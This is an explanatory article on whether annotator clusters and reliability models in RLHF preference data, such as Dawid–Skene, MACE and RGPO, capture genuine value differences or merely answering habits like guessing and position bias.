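# Annotator clusters that reflect reliability or answering habits instead of values

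## What is an annotator cluster, and what might it contain?

An annotator cluster is a group of people that a statistical method infers from how they label, rate or compare items, without any record of who belongs together. Researchers who train language models on human judgements use such clusters to represent disagreement. If some annotators consistently prefer one kind of answer and others prefer another, the method puts them in different groups and fits each group separately. Clusters are usually interpreted as groups with shared values or tastes, but the method picks up shared habits just as readily, such as how people guess, which option they click by default and which part of a rating scale they use.

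### From judgements to a reward model

Most of the judgements discussed here come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a language model on people's opinions of its answers. In a preference comparison, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings by about 1,500 people from 75 countries. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and the annotator preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

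Developers then train a reward model, a model that gives any response a score, on many thousands of such choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well.

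Some datasets contain ratings instead. In HelpSteer2, annotators rate each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and developers can fit the reward model to these ratings by minimising the squared error. With either kind of data, developers normally fit one function $r$ for all annotators, either by taking the majority vote on each item or by pooling all the votes.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often a single $r$ has to represent annotators who disagree. In MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, people disagreed about the better response on 39% of pairs, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2 the figure was 24%. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. The most common cause was response length, in 38% of the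 MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Prompts that left the task open were a cause in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

The method does not quite support that conclusion, because the researchers inferred causes from the texts without asking the annotators. In one pair, a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer discuss whether gold or silver makes the better gift. "Verbosity" explains the annotators' disagreement equally well whether the person who chose the long answer wanted detail or clicked on whatever looked more substantial.

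People also disagree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites work in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The survey sorts the sources of disagreement into the data (an ambiguous text), the task (vague guidelines, a tiring interface) and the annotator. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn.

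### Why researchers look for hidden groups

Suppose that when a request is risky, half of the annotators prefer the response that refuses with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. A single Bradley–Terry model fits 0.5 and gives the two responses equal scores, which matches neither group. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when choices come from a mixture of groups with different scores, a single reward function leaves an error however flexible it is, and the error grows as the groups move apart. *MiCRo* instead fits a weighted sum of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own reward function $r_k$. The weights depend on the prompt, and each comparison has a hidden group, whereas other methods attach the group to the person.

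Clustering is appealing because nobody has to ask annotators about their politics or religion first. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends modelling several latent user types to treat disagreement as signal. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), just two clusters kept 60% and 51% of the usable information about individual raters on two datasets. Those are good results for prediction, but they don't show that the clusters reflect values, because answering habits can be predictable too.

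### What a latent class model picks up

The general form behind many of these methods is the latent class model, which social scientists use to sort people by their answers to questionnaires. Every annotator belongs to one unseen group, and each group has its own probability of giving each answer to each item. Within a group, one answer carries no further information about the next. *Regularized Latent Class Analysis for Polytomous Item Responses* gives the standard formula, which for $C$ groups and $I$ items is:

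$$P(X = x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P(U=c) \prod_{i=1}^{I} P(X_i = x_i \mid U=c)$$

$U$ is the group, $P(U=c)$ is that group's share of the annotators, and the product runs over one person's answers $x_1, \dots, x_I$. The researcher chooses $C$, and the fitting procedure finds the shares and probabilities that make the whole table of answers most probable.

The formula doesn't refer to values or to whether annotators read the item. Suppose annotators judge ten close comparisons, with the responses in the same order for everyone. Eighty percent read both responses and choose the first one half the time. The other twenty percent always choose the first without reading. Overall, the first response wins 60% of the choices, so a model with one group predicts that $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6% of annotators, will choose it all ten times. About 20% actually do. Adding a second group whose members choose the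 first response with probability 1 greatly improves the fit. The model then assigns anyone who chose the first response all ten times to that group with more than 99% probability.

Now suppose that the first response in all ten pairs was also the more cautious one, and that the twenty percent read every word and strongly preferred caution. The table of answers, the cluster and the 99% would all be the same.

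Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, study models that split survey respondents into an attentive and a careless class. They warn that even cleanly separated classes may reflect something other than carelessness. A high membership probability means that a respondent very likely belongs to a class if the model's assumptions hold, but the researcher chooses what to call that class. Sometimes the answering habit is clear enough to name the class after it. In *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, a study of job satisfaction ratings from 0 to 10, one class used the two end points so heavily that the researchers labelled it "extreme" response style.

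### Reliability, response style and value difference

Reliability, or competence, is how far an annotator's answers depend on the content of the item rather than on guessing or inattention. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to include it in the Bradley–Terry model, which is to multiply the score difference by a personal number $\beta$, so that the probability of choosing $A$ becomes $\sigma(\beta(r(x,A) - r(x,B)))$. An annotator with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a high $\beta$ nearly always chooses the response with the higher score. Because $r$ is the same for every annotator, $\beta$ measures agreement with a shared ranking, which reflects reliability only where there is a single ranking to agree with.

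A response style is a stable way of using the answer options that does not depend on what the item says. (Zhang and colleagues instead use the term for the style of a model's text.) For example, some people favour the ends of a scale and others the middle. Research reviewed in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* suggests that these tendencies last over time and carry over from one trait to another, so a pattern can be stable without reflecting a value.

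Response styles also appear in preference data. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) found that PRISM annotators compress, stretch or shift the 0–100 scale, and that a single line from model score to human rating matches no individual. Fitting a separate line for each of 1,394 annotators, pulled towards the average when an annotator had little data, cut the error on held-out ratings by 8.58%. Much of that gain remained when Raj shuffled the model's scores, so that part came from some people rating higher than others. An upward-sloping line cannot change which of two responses a person ranks higher, so disagreements about order need another explanation.

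A value difference is a stable disagreement about what makes a response good or harmful, between people who read the item and understood the question. At the other extreme, a spammer answers without regard to content, either at random or in a fixed pattern. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, tested 743 online participants and found only a modest overall link between low effort and response style. They suggest that the two may differ in degree of effort, since someone with a response style may still glance at the item. The two are still easy to confuse when every answer is "4".

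### Five imaginary annotators

In a hypothetical study, each annotator compares 100 pairs of responses. For each pair, they choose the better response or call a tie, and rate both from 1 to 5. The two responses appear in a random order for each annotator, who sees every pair again a week later with the order reversed. The majority prefers the longer response in 60 of the pairs.

The careful dissenter reads everything, agrees with the majority on 70 pairs, and disagrees on 30 that involve risky requests. The guesser chooses at random. The first-picker always chooses the response that appears first. The straightliner gives every item the same rating and calls every pair a tie. The length-chooser picks the longer response without considering its content.

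| Annotator | Agrees with majority | Chooses the response shown first | Same verdict when the order is reversed | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful dissenter | 70 of 100 | about 50 | nearly always | vary with content |
| Guesser | about 50 | about 50 | about half of the time | scattered |
| First-picker | about 50 | 100 | never | higher for whatever comes first |
| Straightliner | 0 | 0 | always (a tie) | 4 throughout |
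| Length-chooser | 60 | about 50 | always | rise with word count |

The dissenter and the length-chooser are hard to tell apart. Both answer consistently, ignore screen position, and disagree with the majority fairly often. The dissenter disagrees on one subject, while the length-chooser disagrees on exactly the 40 pairs where the majority did not prefer the longer text. A table of only names, item numbers and choices doesn't record subject or length, so it doesn't show what each annotator's disagreements have in common.

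How the first-picker appears in the data depends on what the dataset records. If it stores only which response won, the random order makes this person's record look like the guesser's. If every annotator had seen the same order, all the first-pickers would have given the same 100 answers and formed one of the tightest clusters in the data. For the straightliner, the length of the task matters. Uglanova and colleagues note that an attentive person is quite likely to give three identical answers in a row, but two hundred are much less likely.

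### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to treat a habit as a viewpoint. For example, a researcher might find a cluster of annotators who habitually choose the longer answer, notice that their choices are also more detailed, and describe them as people who value thoroughness. A developer might then train a reward model to serve them.

The other error is to mistake a viewpoint for poor work. The dissenter's 70% agreement looks like mediocre accuracy to anyone who takes the majority as the truth. Models in the tradition of Dawid and Skene (1979) assume one true label per item, so they treat disagreement as annotator error, as Xu and Jurgens explain. The same error can occur in data cleaning, where Alarcon and Lee note that Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of how far someone's answers lie from everyone else's, can flag people who answer earnestly but have unusual opinions.

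Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. A strict filter that relies on agreement alone will probably remove the dissenter along with the annotator who chooses by length. A method that treats every stable pattern as a perspective will count choosing by length as one.

### Cases that fit neither description

Some annotators have no opinion to report. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts annotation responses into four types, ranging from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. It draws on a 1964 finding that, on several issues in political surveys, the same people gave close to random answers when asked again months later. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a user typing "Hello" and the model offering help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such inconsistency need not be laziness, since it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks,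 and a greeting gives even a conscientious person very little to judge. The same annotator might be reliable on medical advice, so a single reliability figure per person can mislead.

Others form a preference on the spot. One annotator rated the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The reply can be read as balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the annotator rated it according to whichever reading came to mind. The two ratings contain some information about the person's values, but less than either rating alone would suggest.

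An annotator may read both responses and prefer the fuller one. By the definitions above, this preference counts as a value difference, but on most pairs the annotator makes the same choices as someone who only looks at length.

Clusters might also reflect different interpretations of the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Each can apply that reading with complete consistency, so repeating the items will not expose the problem. Clustering could separate these annotators, and the clusters would reflect attentive work and real preferences, but the annotators would have been answering different questions. The designers should then rewrite the instructions rather than train separate reward models, which may be the right response to a difference in values.

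## How do annotator-quality models treat disagreement?

Annotator-quality models simultaneously estimate the correct label for each item and how often each annotator gives it. Researchers use them mostly in crowdsourcing, where nobody knows the correct labels in advance and some annotators click through the task without reading. The models are good at finding these annotators, but because they assume one true label per item, they can score a careful annotator who disagrees with the others as badly as a careless one.

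### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates when several doctors record conflicting histories for the same patients and nobody has the true answers. Crowdsourcing researchers later adopted the method for many kinds of labels.

In the model, each item $i$ has one true label $T_i$, which nobody observes. A share $\pi_t$ of all items has the true label $t$. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that this annotator answers $k$ when the true label is $t$. The diagonal holds the chances of a correct answer. If annotator $j$ gave item $i$ the label $y_{ij}$, the probability of the whole dataset, with $N$ items and $K$ possible labels, is:

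$$P(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{K} \pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

The inner product runs over the annotators who labelled item $i$, and the sum covers every possible true label. This is the latent class formula with the roles reversed, so the hidden classes contain items and the model has no groups of people.

Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and describes the model as simplified but widely used in crowdsourcing. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds the assumption that an annotator's answer depends on an item only through its true label. The model therefore gives someone who is strict about medical questions and lenient about legal ones a single matrix that averages the two.

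With the true labels in hand, anyone could fill in the matrices by counting. With the matrices in hand, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between the two calculations. The expectation step uses the current matrices to compute $\gamma_{it}$, the probability that item $i$ has true label $t$:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

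The maximisation step then recounts each annotator's answers, with every item counting towards label $t$ in proportion to $\gamma_{it}$:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{it}$$

The sums in the formula for $C^{(j)}$ cover the items that annotator $j$ labelled. No round makes the data less probable under the model, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

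The model can still reach the wrong answer. Swapping "yes" and "no" in every true label, and swapping the rows of every matrix to match, leaves the model fitting exactly as well as before. The labels alone therefore can't show whether most annotators are right or most are wrong, and researchers have to assume that most are right. They can do this by starting EM from the majority vote or by using a prior that favours better-than-chance annotators. For two labels, *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the guide to the statistical modelling program Stan, suggests a prior that puts five times as much weight on each correct answer as on the wrong one.

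The model can do better than a majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which 20% of items have true label 1 and the rest have true label 2. Two annotators answer 1, and a third answers 2. The first annotator answers 1 for 75% of true 1s and 40% of true 2s, and the second does so for 65% and 30%. The third answers 2 for 10% of true 1s and 80% of true 2s. Multiplying each label's share by the probabilities of the three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for label 2. Label 2 therefore has an 89% probability, although most of the annotators chose label 1. This is partly because label 1 is rare, but label 2 would still have a 66% probability if both labels were equally common.

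Spammers, whose answers don't depend on the true label, don't affect the model's estimate of that label. For example, an annotator who answers 1 on 90% of items, whatever the truth, has two identical rows in their confusion matrix, so each answer multiplies the likelihoods of both labels by the same number. An annotator who is wrong every time on a yes/no task is as informative as one who is right every time, because the model reverses the answers.

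In *Permutation-Invariant Consensus over Crowdsourced Labels*, Giancola, Paffenroth and Whitehill (2018) develop this idea for annotators who swap labels, such as someone who labels fear as surprise and vice versa. They note that this happens particularly when annotators and the people in the photographs have different cultural backgrounds. Their model uses such answers as evidence, but it still translates them into a single correct labelling and assumes that the annotator swaps the labels on every subject.

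### Where one true label makes sense

Researchers still use the Dawid–Skene model, often with software as the annotator. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to an AI system that looks at a tissue slide several times and names the organ each time. The tissue comes from one organ, so the correct answer doesn't depend on opinion. EM recovered the system's main errors, such as reading heart as muscle, without being given any correct labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene for combining labels from several language models that may have different biases.

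Word meanings are less clear-cut. Passonneau and Carpenter asked 228 crowd workers to choose the dictionary senses of 45 words, with about a thousand sentences per word and up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of the words, their annotator-quality model gave more than 80% of the inferred senses a probability above 99%, although trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of the same words. For the verb "meet", the trained annotators and the crowd differed systematically. In 19% of cases, the trained annotator chose the sense of filling a want or need, while the crowd's most common answer was satisfying a condition. The next version of the dictionary dropped the crowd's sense. The model's probabilities assume that each sentence has exactly one right label, and fitting the model doesn't test that assumption.

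### MACE

For four labels, a confusion matrix has twelve free numbers per annotator, which is a lot to estimate from someone who labelled thirty items. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, reduced this to four. They designed MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) for labels from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. On each item, annotator $j$ tries with probability $\theta_j$ and otherwise spams. Trying always produces the true label. Spamming produces a draw from the annotator's own distribution $\xi_j$, which is the same for every item:

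$$P(y_{ij}=k \mid T_i=t) = \theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[k=t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jk}$$

The annotator's competence is $\theta_j$, and $\xi_j$ describes their clicking habit. An annotator with a competence of 0.7 who clicks "yes" whenever they aren't trying will say "yes" to every item whose true label is "yes", and to 30% of the rest.

Hovy and colleagues acknowledge that people on Mechanical Turk sometimes try and fail, but to keep their model simple, they assumed that anyone who tries gives the correct answer. The model therefore treats every answer that differs from the inferred truth as spam, even when a dissenter gave it sincerely.

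MACE did well as a spam detector. The researchers tested it on three language tasks that experts had also labeled, so they knew each annotator's accuracy. With the better of two fitting methods, MACE's competence estimates correlated with that accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for an annotator's average agreement with the others. The gains in label accuracy were smaller. MACE reached 93% against 90% for majority voting on one task and 94% against 93% on another, and there was no difference on the third.

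In simulations with 20 annotators, MACE recovered the right labels with fewer good annotators than majority voting needed. The bad annotators either answered at random or always gave the same label. None of the simulations included a group with its own shared opinion, so they don't show how MACE would score such a group.

Hovy and colleagues also make a good argument against filtering annotators by agreement. Removing whoever agrees least always raises the agreement among those who remain, so the filtering could continue until only one annotator is left. MACE instead keeps everyone and gives them different weights, but those weights still depend on an inferred truth. The following example shows where that truth comes from.

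### Seven against three

Ten annotators judge whether each of 100 responses is harmful. Seven share one view, under which 50 responses are harmful and 50 are not. The other three read just as carefully but hold the opposite view on 40 responses, 20 that the majority calls harmful and 20 that it calls harmless. For simplicity, nobody makes accidental errors.

EM starts from the vote shares, so the majority's label on each contested item begins with a probability of 70%.

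| | Accuracy of the seven | Accuracy of the three | Probability of the majority's label on a contested item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 70% |
| After one round | 88% | 72% | over 99.99% |
| After two rounds | 100% | 60% | practically 100% |

The first round scores the seven annotators modestly higher than the other three because their answers match the vote shares more closely. Multiplying the seven higher scores together against the three lower ones then raises the majority answer's probability from 70% to near certainty, and the second round scores all ten annotators against that new estimate.

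Because the contested items are split evenly between the labels, the three dissenters get 0.6 in both diagonal cells of their matrices. In MACE, this corresponds to a competence of 0.2 and an even split between "yes" and "no" when spamming, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Someone who read one item in five and tossed a coin for the rest would get the same score.

Two of the dissenters agree with each other on all 100 items. Two independent guessers with 60% accuracy agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of items. The probability that they would agree on all 100 is about 4 in 10²⁹. Even if everyone made mistakes on 5% of items, two dissenters would still agree on about 90%. Such high agreement is evidence against guessing, but once the inferred labels have settled, an annotator's score depends only on those labels and that annotator's own answers.

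The three may agree without sharing a view. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marked names in a text and tended to miss the same obscure ones, so they agreed with each other but were wrong. Three people who use the same shortcut would also agree. The pattern does rule out that the three guessed independently.

The dissenters' low score can cause the model to overrule them on later items, even when they are the majority. Suppose the three dissenters, each with a score of 60%, call a new response harmful, and one annotator with a score of 95% calls it harmless. A plain vote gives "harmful" by three to one. If the two labels are equally common, Dawid–Skene compares 0.95 × 0.4³ with 0.05 × 0.6³ and gives "harmless" a probability of 85%.

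The scores also depend on who signed up. If the study had recruited seven people with the dissenting view and three with the other, the model would have treated the dissenting view as the truth and given the other three a score of 60%, even if everyone had read just as carefully as before.

### Adding difficulty and correlation

A natural reply is that the model should account for item difficulty. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that Dawid–Skene misses features of real rating data because it leaves out item properties such as difficulty and how easy the items are to guess. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also covers, sets the probability of a correct answer at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_m\beta_i})$, where $\alpha_m$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ is high for easy items.

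That correction is reasonable for blurred photographs, but it would still misdescribe the three dissenters. When ability and easiness are both positive, GLAD's formula never puts the probability of a correct answer below one half. It can therefore model the dissenters as guessing because the contested items are hard, but they gave the "wrong" answer on those items 40 times out of 40.

Other models drop the assumption that annotators make errors independently. *SURF* (2020) describes extensions of Dawid–Skene that allow correlated answers, so three people who make the same errors no longer count as three independent sources of evidence. These models still treat the shared answers as errors. Treating them as a second legitimate answer would require a model that allows more than one correct answer per item.

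### Communities of similar annotators

Some quality models group annotators. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2014) introduced these groups in *Community-Based Bayesian Aggregation Models for Crowdsourcing* because most crowd workers label too few items to estimate a confusion matrix for each worker. Their model, CommunityBCC, extends Bayesian classifier combination, a version of Dawid–Skene with prior distributions. It assumes that annotators belong to a handful of communities, each with its own confusion matrix, and that each member's matrix is a random variation on the community's. The model can therefore estimate the matrix of someone with five labels mostly from the labels of similar people. The researchers choose the number of communities by comparing how well models with different numbers of them explain the data.

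The method helped most when labels were scarce, with accuracy up to 8.4% higher than the next best method's. When the researchers used all the labels available for items with known answers, the method beat the version without communities on two datasets and lost on two.

Two of the datasets closely resemble preference comparisons. Workers saw two lists of search suggestions, or two pages of search results, side by side and chose one or said they had no preference. The model found the same four communities in both datasets.

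| Community | Search suggestions | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 28% | 4% |
| Mostly accurate | 12% | 15% |
| Mostly picks a side | 29% | 47% |
| Almost always "no preference" | 31% | 34% |

Accuracy here means agreement with trained editorial judges. A third of the workers who compared search results almost never picked one over the other. Venanzi and colleagues call this group "middle class biased", after the middle option on the scale. These workers may not have been paying attention, or they may have wanted to see a bigger difference before calling one page better. A confusion matrix can't show which explanation is right.

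These groups reflect reliability and bias by design, because the model puts annotators with similar confusion matrices in the same community, regardless of which items they disagree about. The three dissenters from the example would be in the same community as the coin-tossers. Suppose another three annotators opposed the majority on a different 40 items, again split evenly between the labels. They would agree with the first three on only 20 of the 100 items, but all six would have the same matrix and so belong to the same community.

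Annotators who share a viewpoint can form their own community if that viewpoint shifts the balance of their labels. For example, people who call every borderline response harmful would have a distinctive confusion matrix with many "false" positives, and they would appear in the model as biased towards "yes".

*Bayesian Nonparametric Crowdsourcing* (2014) also clusters people by confusion matrix. It suggests using the clusters to reward efficient annotators, avoid spammers or write a clearer task description. Only the suggestion about the task description allows that a group may have understood the question differently.

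Annotators can also fall into groups for reasons unrelated to skill or opinion. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) grouped 2,131 volunteers in an astronomy project by which objects they had classified, and found 32 communities. The paper suggests that some of these communities may have formed because people who were free at the same times received the same objects.

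### Reliability scores in language-model training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid–Skene to preference comparisons. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), assumes that each comparison has a latent true preference: response A is better, response B is better, or they tie. RGPO uses EM to infer this preference along with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator. An annotator's reliability score is the average of the matrix's diagonal entries.

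RGPO removes comparisons with an inferred tie from the training data. It weights the others by how strongly the annotators agree, with each vote counting in proportion to the voter's reliability. If $p$ is the weighted share of votes for A, leaving out votes for a tie, the measure of agreement is:

$$s = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. A further function then rescales it.

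In the seven-against-three example, counting votes equally would give $s = 0.12$. With scores of 1 for the majority and 0.6 for the dissenters, $s$ rises to 0.27. Discounting the dissenters makes the comparison look more settled, which gives that comparison more influence on the language model.

The score also depends on how people use the tie option. An annotator who never calls a tie has a zero in one of the three diagonal cells, and so can score at most 0.67 however carefully they read. The 227 annotators in MultiPref averaged 0.646. Some scored below 0.4, close to the one third that someone who ignores the content would get. Huang and colleagues attribute these low scores mainly to annotators having labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so even the lowest scores were mostly not evidence of poor work.

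They also argue that the method does not unfairly penalise people who received ambiguous comparisons. That seems right when EM classes those comparisons as ties. Otherwise the model has no term for difficulty, an omission that Han and colleagues criticise.

The share of ties rose from 12.27% to 29.03% in MultiPref and from 11.71% to 31.90% in HelpSteer2 when RGPO replaced a vote that counted every annotator equally. Huang and colleagues interpret the additional ties as ambiguous comparisons that a simple vote had forced into a decision.

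An annotator-quality model can give a tie the highest probability even when one response has the most votes. Suppose that 35% of comparisons truly favour A, 35% favour B and 30% are ties. When one response is better, each annotator picks it 80% of the time, the other response 10% of the time and a tie 10% of the time. When the responses truly tie, each annotator picks A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time and a tie 20% of the time. If two annotators vote for A, one votes for B and one calls a tie, the model gives a tie a probability of 60%, because scattered votes like these are more common when the responses truly tie.

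A "tie" here means that the votes are scattered, which can happen when the responses are equally good or when people disagree strongly about which is better. RGPO drops the comparison in both cases. The language model then doesn't learn the minority's answer from that comparison, but it doesn't learn the majority's either, so the minority fares better than if it had been outvoted.

### What the benchmark gains measure

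Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three training methods, on two language models and both datasets. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The team measured win rates against older versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks with automatic judges.

When Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% and its AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for response length, from 35.6% to 38.3%. Across all the setups, 32 of 36 win rates rose and four fell slightly, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. Six of those 15 came from the SimPO training method on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training did badly. Llama-3's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate there fell from 31.6% before training to 12.3% with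 ordinary training, and to 25.6% with RGPO.

The gains are real, but it is less clear that they come from knowing which annotators to trust. On MultiPref, RGPO trained on 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177 because it dropped so many as ties. When Huang and colleagues removed the reliability estimation and kept only the weighting, most of the improvement disappeared. But the reliability estimation also determines which comparisons are dropped, so the improvement could come from judging annotators better or from filtering comparisons more strictly. Removing annotations that annotators had marked as guesses or as not confident helped less, but these were only 4% of annotations. A fairer control would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes regardless of who cast them.

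HelpSteer2 gives another reason for doubt. The dataset doesn't record who gave which rating, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were a person. The six positions received reliability scores from 0.479 to 0.699. The researchers acknowledge that the positions don't recover real identities. They argue that the positions differ systematically in average score and in the size of the gaps between responses, and that the benchmark gains suggest the reliability scores are useful. The scores may be useful, but Dawid–Skene will produce one for any column of answers. If a column mixes ratings from different people, its score doesn't measure anyone's care or competence.

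The main difficulty is that the benchmarks can miss harm to people with minority views, because the automatic judge gives only one verdict per response. If training made a model better for seven people in ten and worse for the other three, the win rate could easily go up. To detect this, researchers would need to hold back some of the dissenters' comparisons from training and check whether the trained model still predicts them.

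In Huang and colleagues' examples, RGPO gave a high weight to a comparison where all four annotators preferred the same explanation of a Sierpinski triangle, a geometric pattern. It gave a low weight to one about how to keep food warm, which divided people. They report that disagreement is common in creative writing and subjective advice, and they see the low weight as protection against learning from inconsistent data. That is the right treatment if the disagreement is noise, but if people want different things from advice, the examples suggest that RGPO gives the least weight to the comparisons that would show it.

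The researchers anticipate the objection that there is no single true preference. They write that the latent preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", and describe it as a statistical summary of conflicting annotations. This is a fair defence of the inferred labels, because a developer who trains one model for everybody has to combine the votes, and weighting them may be better than counting them equally.

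The reliability scores are harder to defend if the latent preference only summarises what people said, because an annotator who departs from that summary has an unusual opinion and has not necessarily made an error. Yet the paper describes the diagonal of the confusion matrix as the probability that an annotator "correctly identifies the true preference", and RGPO then gives annotators with low scores less weight in the next summary.

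## Can ratings alone separate a minority view from noise?

Ratings can separate a minority view from random guessing if the same people answer several times and the dataset records who gave each answer. Separating a minority view from a stable habit also requires the study to vary whatever triggers the habit, such as the order of the responses. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine its value. Recruiting more annotators improves the estimate of a quantity only if it is identifiable.

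### One percentage, three populations

In a hypothetical study, a very large number of people each choose once between responses A and B, and 66% choose A. The population could contain a real minority, if 70% of people choose A with probability 0.9 and 30% choose it with probability 0.1. It could instead contain guessers, if 40% choose A with probability 0.9 and 60% toss a coin. Or everyone could share a slight leaning and choose A with probability 0.66, perhaps because the responses are almost equally good.

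A developer would want to treat these populations differently. The real minority might need its own reward model, the guessers' answers are best ignored, and a shared leaning only means that A is slightly better. But the data consist of a single number, and adding a million more people would only make that number more precise, without showing which population produced it.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this in general for anonymous choices between two options. If two populations produce the same percentage, any test that uses only such choices is wrong at least half the time for one of them. They also consider people who would have called a tie if the study had let them. If these people toss a fair coin when forced to choose, up to 68% of the answers in the example could be coin tosses, since 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66. A tie option solves that part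 of the problem if people use it, because researchers can count the ties.

### A second answer from the same people

Now suppose everyone judges a second comparison of the same kind, with the same chance of choosing A as before. In the population with a real minority, the chance that a person chooses A both times is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.570. The other populations give different figures:

| Population | Chooses A on one comparison | Chooses A on both | Gives two different answers |
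|---|---|---|---|
| Real minority | 66% | 57.0% | 18.0% |
| Guessers | 66% | 47.4% | 37.2% |
| Shared leaning | 66% | 43.6% | 44.9% |

Two randomly chosen people disagree 44.9% of the time in all three populations. If everyone shares a leaning, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, but if there is a real minority, they contradict themselves much less often.

Saravanan and colleagues use this gap to measure what they call persistent disagreement, $\tau$. If $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$ are one person's two answers, scored +1 for A and −1 for B, then:

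$$\tau = \mathrm{Cov}\big(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(2)}\big) = 2\,(D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}})$$

Here $D$ is the probability that two answers disagree. The value of $\tau$ is 0.54 for the real minority, 0.15 for the guessers and 0 for the shared leaning. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach a similar result for reward differences. They prove that a broad class of estimators, which covers most practical learning methods, can't consistently estimate from anonymous choices how much these differences vary between people. Pairs of choices by the same person make an approximate estimate possible.

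The 57.0% figure also rules out guessing as the whole explanation. If everyone chose A at least half the time, at most 49% would choose it twice, which would happen if 32% always chose A and 68% picked at random between A and B. So some people must choose B more often than A.

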